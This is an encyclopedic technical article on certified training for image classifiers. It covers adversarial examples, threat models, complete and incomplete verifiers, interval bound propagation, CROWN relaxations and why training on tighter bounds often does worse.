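# Certified training and provably robust network architectures

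## What a robustness certificate proves

Certified training methods build neural networks for which one can prove, for individual inputs, that small changes to the input will not alter the output. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. Some methods compute bounds on the network's output during training and adjust the weights until the bounds are good enough for a proof. Others build the network from layers of known sensitivity, so the bounds follow from the architecture. Both approaches produce a robustness certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change in a specified set, tested or untested, will alter a particular network's output on a particular input.

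### Adversarial examples and threat models

The methods respond to a weakness that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would alter the predicted class. They found such a change, usually too small to see, for every network and sample they studied, and called the altered inputs adversarial examples. Testing with random noise can miss this weakness. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a network still classified about half the digits correctly after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

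Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of how such small changes can have large effects. A linear score is a weighted sum of n input values. An adversary who moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·a·n, where a is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with n even though no value changes by more than ε. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). With ε = 2/255, the score moves by about 24 times the average weight, though each value moves by at most two of the 255 steps on the scale used in image files. Random noise mostly cancels out in the same sum. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same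 attack to work.

A proof of robustness must specify which changes an adversary may make to an input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines a set of allowed perturbations for each input, usually called the threat model. The two most common sets are the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an input x contains every input whose values each differ from those of x by at most ε. The ℓ2 ball contains every input within Euclidean distance ε of x, so it allows a large change to a few values or small changes to many. Both sets only roughly capture which inputs look the same to a person, and Mądry and colleagues left better notions of similarity to later work.

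### The margin and three kinds of accuracy

A classifier computes a score s(x, k) for every class k and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin at x is the score of the correct class y minus the best score among the others:

m(x) = s(x, y) − max over k ≠ y of s(x, k)

A positive margin means a correct prediction. Robustness itself makes no mention of the correct class. In the definition that Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give, a classifier f is robust at x with radius ε if

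f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

A certificate therefore proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network classifies a photograph of a cat as a dog, a certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong answer for every input in the ball around that photograph. Certifying correctness would require the true label, which is not available when the classifier is in use.

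On a test set the labels do exist, and researchers can ask for what share of the inputs the network is both right and robust, which amounts to m(x′) > 0 over the whole ball. This is the true robust accuracy. Computing it exactly is usually out of reach, so papers report numbers on either side of it, along with clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share still classified correctly under a stated set of attacks. A successful attack settles that the network fails on an input. A failed attack settles nothing, since a better one might have succeeded, and the figure can only err on the high side. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which the network is right and a proof of robustness exists. Some inputs are robust without anyone having managed to prove it, so this figure errs on the low side:

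certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, for example, De Palma (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. They average 81.6% clean accuracy, 70.6% accuracy under the standard attack suite AutoAttack, and 64.4% certified accuracy. Their true robust accuracy is between 64.4% and 70.6%.

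Accuracy under attack deserves more suspicion than certified accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack because published defences kept failing under stronger attacks. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and it fell by more than 10% for 13 models. No later attack can lower a certified figure if the proof is sound, and a better verifier can only raise it.

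### Incomplete and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius and tries to prove that the margin stays positive over the ball of that radius around the input. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the smallest margin in the ball. A positive bound proves robustness. If the bound is negative, the result is "unknown", because the true minimum may be far enough above the bound to be positive. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves robustness or finds a counterexample.

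A toy case shows how a bound can fail on a robust network. Most networks in this field use the ReLU, max(0, z), a unit that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the input is a single number x, the ball runs from −1 to 1, and the margin is

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Only one of the two units can be positive at a time, so the margin never falls below 0.5 and the classifier is robust. A verifier that bounds each unit separately does not account for this. It computes a maximum of 1 for each unit, subtracts both from 1.5, and gets a lower bound of −0.5. Splitting the ball at x = 0 gives a tighter bound. For x ≥ 0, the second unit is zero, so the bound is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. For x ≤ 0, the first unit is zero and the bound is again 0.5. Since the bound is positive on both halves, the classifier is provably robust on the whole ball.

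Branch-and-bound does the same on a large scale. It bounds the margin and, where the bound is too weak, splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. In a ReLU network, the natural place to split is an unstable neuron, a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive within the ball. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear on that piece, and linear programming can find the minimum margin there. The difficulty is that n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ pieces.

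Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, reduced the number of cases by postponing splits on ReLU states. As *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, their solver first ignores the ReLU constraints and solves only the linear part of the problem. The bounds it derives along the way often show that a ReLU can be in only one state, so the solver doesn't need to split on it. They used this method to prove properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so plain enumeration would involve about 10⁹⁰ cases. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats Reluplex as a form of branch-and-bound because each split creates two problems, one for each state of the chosen ReLU.

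Probably no algorithm can verify every ReLU network quickly. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether some input in a given region leads to a given kind of output is NP-complete. They translated 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "a or b or c". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU then computes each clause as 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)), which equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network outputs the sum of these values, which equals the number of clauses only if the choice satisfies them all. A fast verifier for every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

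Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two gaps in this proof. It does not show that a satisfying input can be written down compactly, and its check for keeping inputs close to 0 or 1 also accepts 0.5. They repaired both parts, so the result stands, and they showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They also showed that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. The difficulty thus comes from not knowing which state each ReLU is in, so a network with few unstable neurons around its inputs should be much easier to verify than one of the same size with many. Size is still an obstacle in practice, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) write in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that hard verification problems often remain infeasible within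 a reasonable computing budget.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small on the training data. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each training input by the worst loss in the ball B(x) around it:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

If the inner maximum were small enough for every input, no allowed perturbation of those inputs could change the prediction. But computing the maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification, and training would have to do it for every image at every step. Every practical method therefore approximates the maximum, and the approximation can be above or below the true value.

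Adversarial training approximates from below. It runs an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), and trains on the input that the attack finds. PGD starts at a point in the ball and repeats the step

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign of the gradient of L with respect to x′ )

where α is a step size and Π moves the point back into the ball whenever it has left it. Any point in the ball has a loss no greater than the maximum, so the attack yields a lower bound. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think it a close one. From 100,000 random starting points around the same image, PGD ended at very similar loss values, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients would do much better, and granted that isolated points of much higher loss might exist. Pushing down a lower bound, however good, proves nothing about the maximum above it.

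Certified training approximates from above. An incomplete verifier bounds how far each rival class can catch up with the correct one, and the training procedure computes the loss on the worst scores that those bounds permit. The true maximum lies between the two:

loss at the attack's point ≤ worst loss in the ball ≤ loss on the verifier's bounds

When the upper bound is small enough, the same verifier can certify the training input. However, if the verifier is loose, training penalises the network for failures that cannot happen. The verifier must also be fast because it runs at every training step. The usual choice is interval arithmetic, carried through the network layer by layer, which requires the least computation.

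### Robust networks that resist proof

Robustness and certifiability are separate properties, as Brau and colleagues stress. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because a formula gives an input's distance from the decision boundary, but its margins may still be tiny. An ordinary network can be robust at a particular input, and an adversarially trained one at most of its inputs, but hard to certify. As in the toy example, this robustness can depend on relationships between neurons that rule out the bad combinations. A fast verifier does not fully capture these relationships, and its error compounds because each layer's loose bounds are the starting point for the next. Branch-and-bound could recover the lost precision by splitting on unstable neurons, but neither ordinary nor adversarial training limits their number. De Palma's adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 keeps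 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a branch-and-bound verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images, so the network's true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between roughly those two figures.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a probabilistic alternative that doesn't look inside the network. It replaces a classifier f with one that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that f chooses most often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved that if the winning class has probability p > 1/2 under the noise, the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that a small shift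 of the input can change f's output arbitrarily but cannot change the distribution of noisy points by much. The method's great advantage is that it works on any classifier. However, the guarantee applies to the vote and not to f, and it holds only with high probability because p has to be estimated from samples. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) puts the original procedure at up to 100,000 noisy copies per image on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and at more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images.

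### The usual datasets and radii

Most comparisons of deterministic methods use a few fixed settings. For the ℓ∞ ball these are CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, at 1/255. Work on ℓ2 certificates, which mostly concerns networks with a known limit on their sensitivity, usually reports CIFAR-10 at 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 1. The radii are written as fractions of 255 because computers store each colour value in an image as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The smallest change an image file can record is therefore 1/255. The table gives the radii in these steps.

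| Dataset | Ball | Radius | Most that one colour value can change | Change per value if all change equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞ | 1/255 | 1 step | 1 step |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 2 steps | 2 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 36/255 | 36 steps | 0.6 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 72/255 | 72 steps | 1.3 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 108/255 | 108 steps | 1.9 steps |
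| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 1 | 255 steps | 4.6 steps |

A certified accuracy means little without its norm and radius. De Palma's method certifies 64.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 35.1% at 8/255, with a separately trained network for each. Even the larger radius is only about 3% of the brightness range, so it covers brightening a whole picture by eight steps but not by nine. Shifting the picture sideways by a single pixel usually falls outside the radius too, because the values along sharp edges change by far more than eight steps.

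## Training on interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each neuron's value with an interval that contains every value the neuron can take as the input varies within the ℓ∞ ball. The intervals of a layer form a box, and IBP computes each box from the one before it. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev first trained a network on such bounds in 2018, as one case of a framework called differentiable abstract interpretation. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) later applied the framework to much larger networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that plain intervals could give better results than the tighter bounds other groups were training on, if the training was set up carefully enough.

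### From the input box to the margin

A box has a centre μ and a radius r, with one entry of each per neuron. At the input, μ is the image and every entry of r is ε. A linear layer (fully connected or convolutional) with weights W and biases b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values appear because an adversary can push each incoming value up or down, whichever moves the result further. For a single layer these bounds are exact: some corner of the incoming box attains each of them.

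Activation functions such as ReLU, tanh and sigmoid never decrease, so the lowest input gives the lowest output and the highest input the highest. The new interval is therefore

[ ReLU(μ′ − r′), ReLU(μ′ + r′) ]

and its midpoint and half-width are the centre and radius for the next layer. At the output, the lower bound on the correct class's score minus the upper bound on a rival's score is a lower bound on the margin against that rival.

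Bounding two class scores separately with IBP and then subtracting them gives a loose bound on the margin. Suppose the correct class scores 2h + 1 and a rival scores 2h, with h between 0 and 1. The margin is always 1, but the separate bounds give a lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the last layer with the subtraction. The difference between two scores is a linear function of the last hidden layer, with the difference between the two weight rows as its weights, so they bound that function directly.

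Computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP and 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps. A method with a tighter convex relaxation took two minutes per epoch.

### A network that IBP cannot certify

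The toy network from the previous section has one input x in [−1, 1], two hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the margin m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. IBP bounds the margin as follows.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| x and −x, each before its ReLU | 0 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| h₁ and h₂, each | 0.5 | 0.5 | [0, 1] |
| m | 0.5 | 1 | [−0.5, 1.5] |

The bound is below the true minimum of 0.5 because it is the value at h₁ = h₂ = 1, a corner of the box that no input can reach.

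If both output weights shrink to 0.7, then m = 1.5 − 0.7h₁ − 0.7h₂. Its interval now has centre 0.8 and radius 0.7, so IBP certifies the network with a margin of 0.1. For any positive weight w, the IBP bound is 1.5 − 2w, while the true worst margin is 1.5 − w. The network is therefore robust for every w below 1.5, but IBP can certify it only when w is below 0.75. Training on the bound pushes w down through the range between these values, even though the network is already robust there.

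This change only made the network less sensitive, so its margin now varies by 0.7 over the ball instead of 1. The bound still does not account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ exclude each other. In a real network, the same weights also process other images, and the network may need the larger variation to distinguish some of them. This is one way that IBP training reduces clean accuracy.

A second way to tighten the bound is to give the second unit a bias of −1, so that h₂ = ReLU(−x − 1). IBP then computes the worst margin exactly, 0.5, because the unit is zero on the whole ball, but the unit contributes nothing there. Real networks show signs of both changes. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of IBP-trained networks were extremely sparse, and concluded that the method strongly limits a network's capacity.

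### The loss and its schedules

Training needs a loss to go with the bounds. Gowal and colleagues build a set of worst-case scores ŝ, in which the correct class gets its lower bound and every other class its upper bound. They apply the usual cross-entropy loss ℓ both to these and to the clean scores s:

L = κ · ℓ(s, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ŝ, y)

The weight κ starts at 1, which gives ordinary training, and falls to 0.5 or 0, whichever works better on the dataset. Meanwhile ε rises from 0 to its target. On CIFAR-10, ε stayed at 0 for the first 5,000 steps and rose over the next 50,000, out of 100,000 in all. The training radius was also 10% larger than the radius that was to be certified.

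Raising ε gradually is essential. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, no network trained without the gradual increase exceeded 11.35% accuracy. This is the share of the digit 1 in the test set, so those networks probably predicted the same digit for every image. When the boxes are enormous from the start, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to make the output constant. Starting from ε = 0 lets the network learn to classify first and then adapt as the boxes slowly grow. Merging the last layer matters less. With a softplus loss in place of cross-entropy, merging improved certified accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on the smallest of three networks and by less on the larger two.

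The table gives the first results from Gowal and colleagues as percentages of test images. They used a mixed-integer solver as the complete verifier and gave it ten minutes per image.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Certified by IBP alone | Certified by the solver | Best earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9 | 97.1 | 97.8 | 96.3 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 80.7 |
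| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.2 | 44.1 | 50.0 | 53.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.5 | 31.6 | 32.0 | 21.8 |

For comparison, De Palma's 2026 networks certify 64.4% and 35.1% on the two CIFAR-10 settings. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev's first figures are hard to compare with those of Gowal and colleagues, because the two groups normalised images differently and so used different radii. Gowal and colleagues say that their own results were significantly better and that Mirman's group confirmed this.

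At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the solver certifies only half a percentage point more accuracy than IBP. Interval bounds would prove almost nothing on an arbitrary network, but training has adapted this one so that they are nearly sufficient. At 2/255, the solver adds almost six points, and a tighter relaxation had already achieved a better result.

### Exploding boxes and dead units

Those CIFAR-10 networks needed 3,200 epochs, many of them spent raising ε slowly. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traced the need for such long schedules to two faults and cut training to 160 epochs.

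The first problem is that standard initial weights make the intervals widen from layer to layer. If n values feed each neuron and the average absolute weight is a, a linear layer multiplies the average interval width by n·a. In an untrained network the ReLU then halves it on average, so each layer multiplies the width by n·a/2. Under Xavier initialisation, a common default, this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Standard initialisations are designed for ordinary signals, whose positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so that a sum of n terms grows only like √n. Interval widths are all positive, so they don't cancel. Shi and colleagues therefore draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes a = 2/n and the growth factor exactly 1.

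The second fault of IBP training is that it switches off too many units. A ReLU whose input stays below zero over the whole ball outputs an interval of width zero, so minimising the loss tends to switch units off, as in the toy network with the added bias. A unit that is off for most images doesn't help tell them apart, and it blocks the gradients that might reactivate it. Batch normalisation keeps more units active by shifting and rescaling each neuron's input according to its average and spread over a batch of images, which moves the intervals back towards zero. Shi and colleagues put it after every layer, whereas earlier work had used it in only some.

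They also add two penalties that fade to zero as ε rises to its target. One applies when a layer's average interval is much wider than the input's. The other applies when the active units contribute far more, or far less, than the dead ones to the layer's mean and variance.

Their ablation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 used CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network that is the usual test bed. Certified accuracy was 30.6% without batch normalisation, 30.8% with normalisation after the convolutions alone, and 33.0% with normalisation after every layer. Adding only the new initialisation then lowered it to 32.4%, perhaps because the initialisation reduces the variance of the outputs early on, when training is still close to ordinary training. Adding the two penalties instead gave 33.7%, and adding both the penalties and the initialisation gave 34.4%. The initialisation, which has the neatest theory,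 therefore helped only in combination with the penalties.

The best of five runs certified 35.0% using interval bounds alone, after less than three hours on one graphics card. That is less than a percentage point from De Palma's 2026 figure. Kaulen and colleagues found that later methods have improved on well-tuned older ones by less than their papers claimed, especially at large radii. All the leading methods still use the penalties from 2021, and most now combine the IBP loss with attacks, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) do in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

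### How tight the boxes become

The width of an IBP box depends on both how sensitive the network is and how loosely the box fits the true outputs. To measure the fit separately, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define tightness τ as the width of the smallest box that contains all the true outputs, divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. When τ = 1, the IBP box is as small as possible. In the toy network, the true margin covers a range of 1 and the IBP interval a range of 2, so τ = 0.5. Shrinking the output weights to 0.7 makes the network certifiable, but the ranges become 0.7 and 1.4, so τ is still 0.5. Switching off the second unit raises τ to 1.

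Most of the theory concerns deep linear networks, which have layers but no activation functions. For weight matrices W₁ to W_L and an input box of radius ε in every coordinate, the radii of the two output boxes are

smallest box: |W_L ··· W₁| ε

IBP box: |W_L| ··· |W₁| ε

Here ε is a vector of equal entries. The only difference is that IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices rather than after. If two hidden units both equal x and the output is their difference, the output is always 0, yet IBP gives it a radius of 2ε.

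The two boxes agree only if, for each pair of an input and an output, every path between them through the hidden units contributes with the same sign. In a two-layer network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, one can freely choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the overall map, or 19 of 100 when d = 10. Mao and colleagues attribute some of the lost accuracy to this condition, since a network that satisfies it can represent far fewer functions.

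At random initialisation, the condition is far from holding. The true radius comes from a sum of random terms that partly cancel, while the IBP radius comes from a sum of absolute values. The tightness of a two-layer linear network therefore falls as 1/√d with the number d of hidden units, and is about 0.056 at d = 500. Tightness also falls exponentially with depth, because each further pair of layers multiplies it by another such factor. Rescaling the initial weights does not change tightness, so the initialisation of Shi and colleagues keeps the boxes from growing but does not make them tighter.

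For ReLU networks, finding the smallest box takes too much computation, so Mao and colleagues measure τ for a vanishingly small ball, in which every ReLU keeps its state. This local measure misses errors like those in the toy network, where only one unit is active at any x other than 0 and the local τ is a perfect 1. They respond that only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and at the radii researchers usually study. On a small MNIST network, the local value stayed within 0.5% of the exact one up to the training radius.

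Training on IBP bounds greatly increases tightness. Mao and colleagues prove this tendency for linear networks under some assumptions and measure it on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The table also includes two other certified training methods, COLT and SABR. COLT trains layer by layer without interval bounds, while SABR propagates a smaller box inside the ball. COLT's accuracies come from earlier work.

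| Training | Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Tightness | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2 | 0.001 | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4 | 0.009 | 60.7 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3 | 0.007 | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7 | 0.057 | 26.7 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

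Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii. Certified accuracy also falls at 2/255, where a branch-and-bound verifier can make up for loose boxes and the extra tightness is mostly unnecessary. At 8/255 the ranking by certified accuracy nearly reverses, and the two methods with tight boxes certify over four points more than COLT. High tightness is therefore useful only when the ball is large, and how large probably depends on the verifier's strength. Boxes also have limits as a proof method that training cannot remove.

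The network's depth and width also matter. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell, although a deeper network ought to fit its training data better. Widening CNN-7 by up to 16 times kept raising certified training accuracy, with diminishing returns. This fits the results at initialisation, where extra depth loosens the bounds far more than extra width does, leaving training more to tighten. Some theory also favours width. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) analysed when IBP training converges, and Mao and colleagues summarise related work as showing that it reaches a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough.

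The gains from width are small on test images. Doubling CNN-7's width raised IBP's certified accuracy from 55.9% to 56.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 19.5% to 19.9% on TinyImageNet. In Mao and colleagues' results, plain IBP dropped slightly at 8/255, from 34.2% to 34.0%, although they write that width helped in every setting.

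## Tighter relaxations and why training on them did worse

Networks trained on tighter convex relaxations have often ended up with lower certified accuracy than networks trained with IBP. This is surprising because a tighter relaxation can prove far more about an ordinarily trained network. It partly tracks how each ReLU's output depends on its input, which IBP ignores.

### The triangle relaxation

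Take an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Its graph runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains the graph is the triangle with those three corners:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Wong and Kolter brought this triangle relaxation into certified training in 2018. Stable ReLUs and linear layers need no relaxation, because they are linear over the whole ball.

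In the toy network, with margin m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂ and x in [−1, 1], both hidden units have inputs between −1 and 1. The top edges of their triangles are

h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2

h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2

The right-hand sides add up to 1 for every x, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is its true minimum. IBP's bound was −0.5. Under the triangle relaxation, h₁ can reach 1 only at x = 1, where the other line forces h₂ to 0.

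The triangle relaxation is not always exact, because it constrains each unit's output only through that unit's own input, with no direct constraints between units. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is 0 for every x. But for x in [−1, 1], the relaxation allows the first copy to be 0.5 and the second to be 0 at x = 0, so its upper bound is 0.5, compared with 1 for IBP.

### Linear bounds passed backward

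Using all three edges of every triangle requires a linear program for each bound, which is too slow for training. Faster methods keep one line above the graph, the top edge of the triangle, and one line below it. For the lower line, DeepZ, which is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's method, uses a line through the origin parallel to the top edge. CROWN, published in 2018 and mathematically identical to DeepPoly, uses y ≥ 0 when −l ≥ u and y ≥ z otherwise, because this choice leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines.

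To find a lower bound on the margin, CROWN starts at the output and works backward:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each hidden unit by its lower line if its coefficient is positive and by its upper line if it is negative. The result is a linear function of the inputs to those ReLUs.
3. Substitute the linear layer that produced those inputs, which loses nothing.
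4. Repeat until only the image x remains, in the form p·x + q.

The smallest value of this function in the ℓ∞ ball around an image x₀ is p·x₀ + q − ε(|p₁| + … + |pₙ|). In the toy network both coefficients are −1, so we substitute both upper lines, and x cancels before we replace it with an interval. IBP substitutes intervals at every layer, so this cancellation can't happen.

The lines depend on l and u, which CROWN computes for each hidden layer with a separate backward pass from that layer to the input. The computation therefore grows with the square of the depth.

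### CROWN-IBP and loss fusion

CROWN-IBP (2020) avoids most of those passes. It computes l and u for the hidden layers with IBP and runs a single backward pass from the output, so computation grows only linearly with depth. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), Balauca, Müller and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with a procedure that evaluates bounds but never differentiates them, which makes the computation times easy to compare. An epoch took 0.09 GPU-hours with IBP bounds, 0.28 with CROWN-IBP and 3.6 with full CROWN.

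The backward pass must still propagate one linear function for each rival class, nine on CIFAR-10 and 199 on TinyImageNet. Loss fusion, also from 2020, removes this factor by treating the cross-entropy loss as the network's last layer and bounding its single output. Kaulen and colleagues explain that this makes separate score differences unnecessary. Even so, Shi and colleagues report that their IBP training took 20 to 60 times less total time than earlier CROWN-IBP and loss-fusion training, and much of that saving came from shorter schedules.

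The original CROWN-IBP defence also changed its bounds during training, starting with CROWN-IBP bounds while the radius was still growing and moving to IBP bounds by the end. This often gave better results than IBP alone. Keeping the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds to the end usually gave worse results.

### The paradox

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five relaxations under the same conditions. They measured the tightness of each relaxation on an ordinarily trained MNIST network by plotting the share of images it certified at each radius and computing the area under the curve. They then trained new networks on each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The hBox relaxation keeps linear layers exact but replaces unstable ReLUs with intervals. The CROWN-IBP in this comparison uses the tighter bounds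 throughout.

| Relaxation | Tightness (area) | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 (%) | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | out of memory |

IBP was the loosest of the five relaxations but gave the best result in five of six combinations of dataset and network. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%. The conclusion was the same with other initialisations, learning rates and optimisers.

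hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network. With the weights that give the highest possible certified accuracy under IBP, hBox certifies at least as many inputs, so its own best weights must be at least as good. Training with hBox nevertheless ended 3.1 points below IBP on MNIST and 9 points below it on CIFAR-10, because gradient descent did not find weights that good.

### Jumps and rough landscapes

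Jovanović and colleagues attribute the worse results to two properties of the bounds as functions of the weights, one of which is discontinuity. An example is the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and a single trainable weight w. For w between −1 and 1 the unit is unstable, because its input z = x + w ranges from l = w − 1 to u = w + 1. When w ≤ 0, CROWN uses the lower line y ≥ 0 and gets a lower bound of 1. When w is just above 0, it switches to y ≥ z and the bound drops to w, which is almost 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. The true minimum is 1 throughout this range, and IBP gives exactly this bound, so CROWN, though generally tighter, is looser than IBP when 0 < w < 1.

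hBox jumps for another reason. Subtract two identical units ReLU(x + w) from each other. While they are unstable, hBox bounds them separately, and its lower bound on the difference approaches −2 as w rises towards 1. At w = 1 both units become stable, their inputs cancel, and the bound leaps to 0. IBP and DeepZ have no such jumps.

The other property is sensitivity. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ along the gradient, IBP and hBox bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN bounds contain the slope u/(u − l), whose numerator and denominator both depend on δ, and each further layer combines many such ratios. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, the bounds can be ratios of polynomials of degree up to 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN, and about 20,000 for CROWN-IBP. These are worst-case degrees, and a real network may behave far better. But such functions can have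 many poor local optima, and Jovanović and colleagues found DeepZ highly sensitive from very early in training.

In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) reached the related conclusion that tightness determines how good the training problem is and smoothness determines how well an optimiser can solve it. They measured how much the loss varies along the path that training takes, found less variation for IBP, and designed a method that combined tight bounds with a similarly smooth loss. Jovanović and colleagues object that the supporting theory assumes a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast the loss can change. Three of the five relaxations violate this condition because their bounds jump.

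All this fits the results, though mostly after the fact. The two properties do not predict how the relaxations rank, since CROWN-IBP has both faults and still came second on CIFAR-10. Jovanović and colleagues got better evidence from a more controlled experiment, in which they loosened IBP by adding up to a fixed amount to each side of every interval before a ReLU. In one version the addition was constant. In the others it depended on the interval's endpoints in a sawtooth pattern, which made the bounds tighter but added jumps. At one setting, the constant version certified 73.4% of MNIST images, and the sawtooth version with the fewest jumps certified 78.3%. A version with 100 times as many jumps certified 68.0%, and one with 1,000 times as many certified 11.3%, which is no better than always predicting the same digit. The extra tightness therefore outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but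 not from many.

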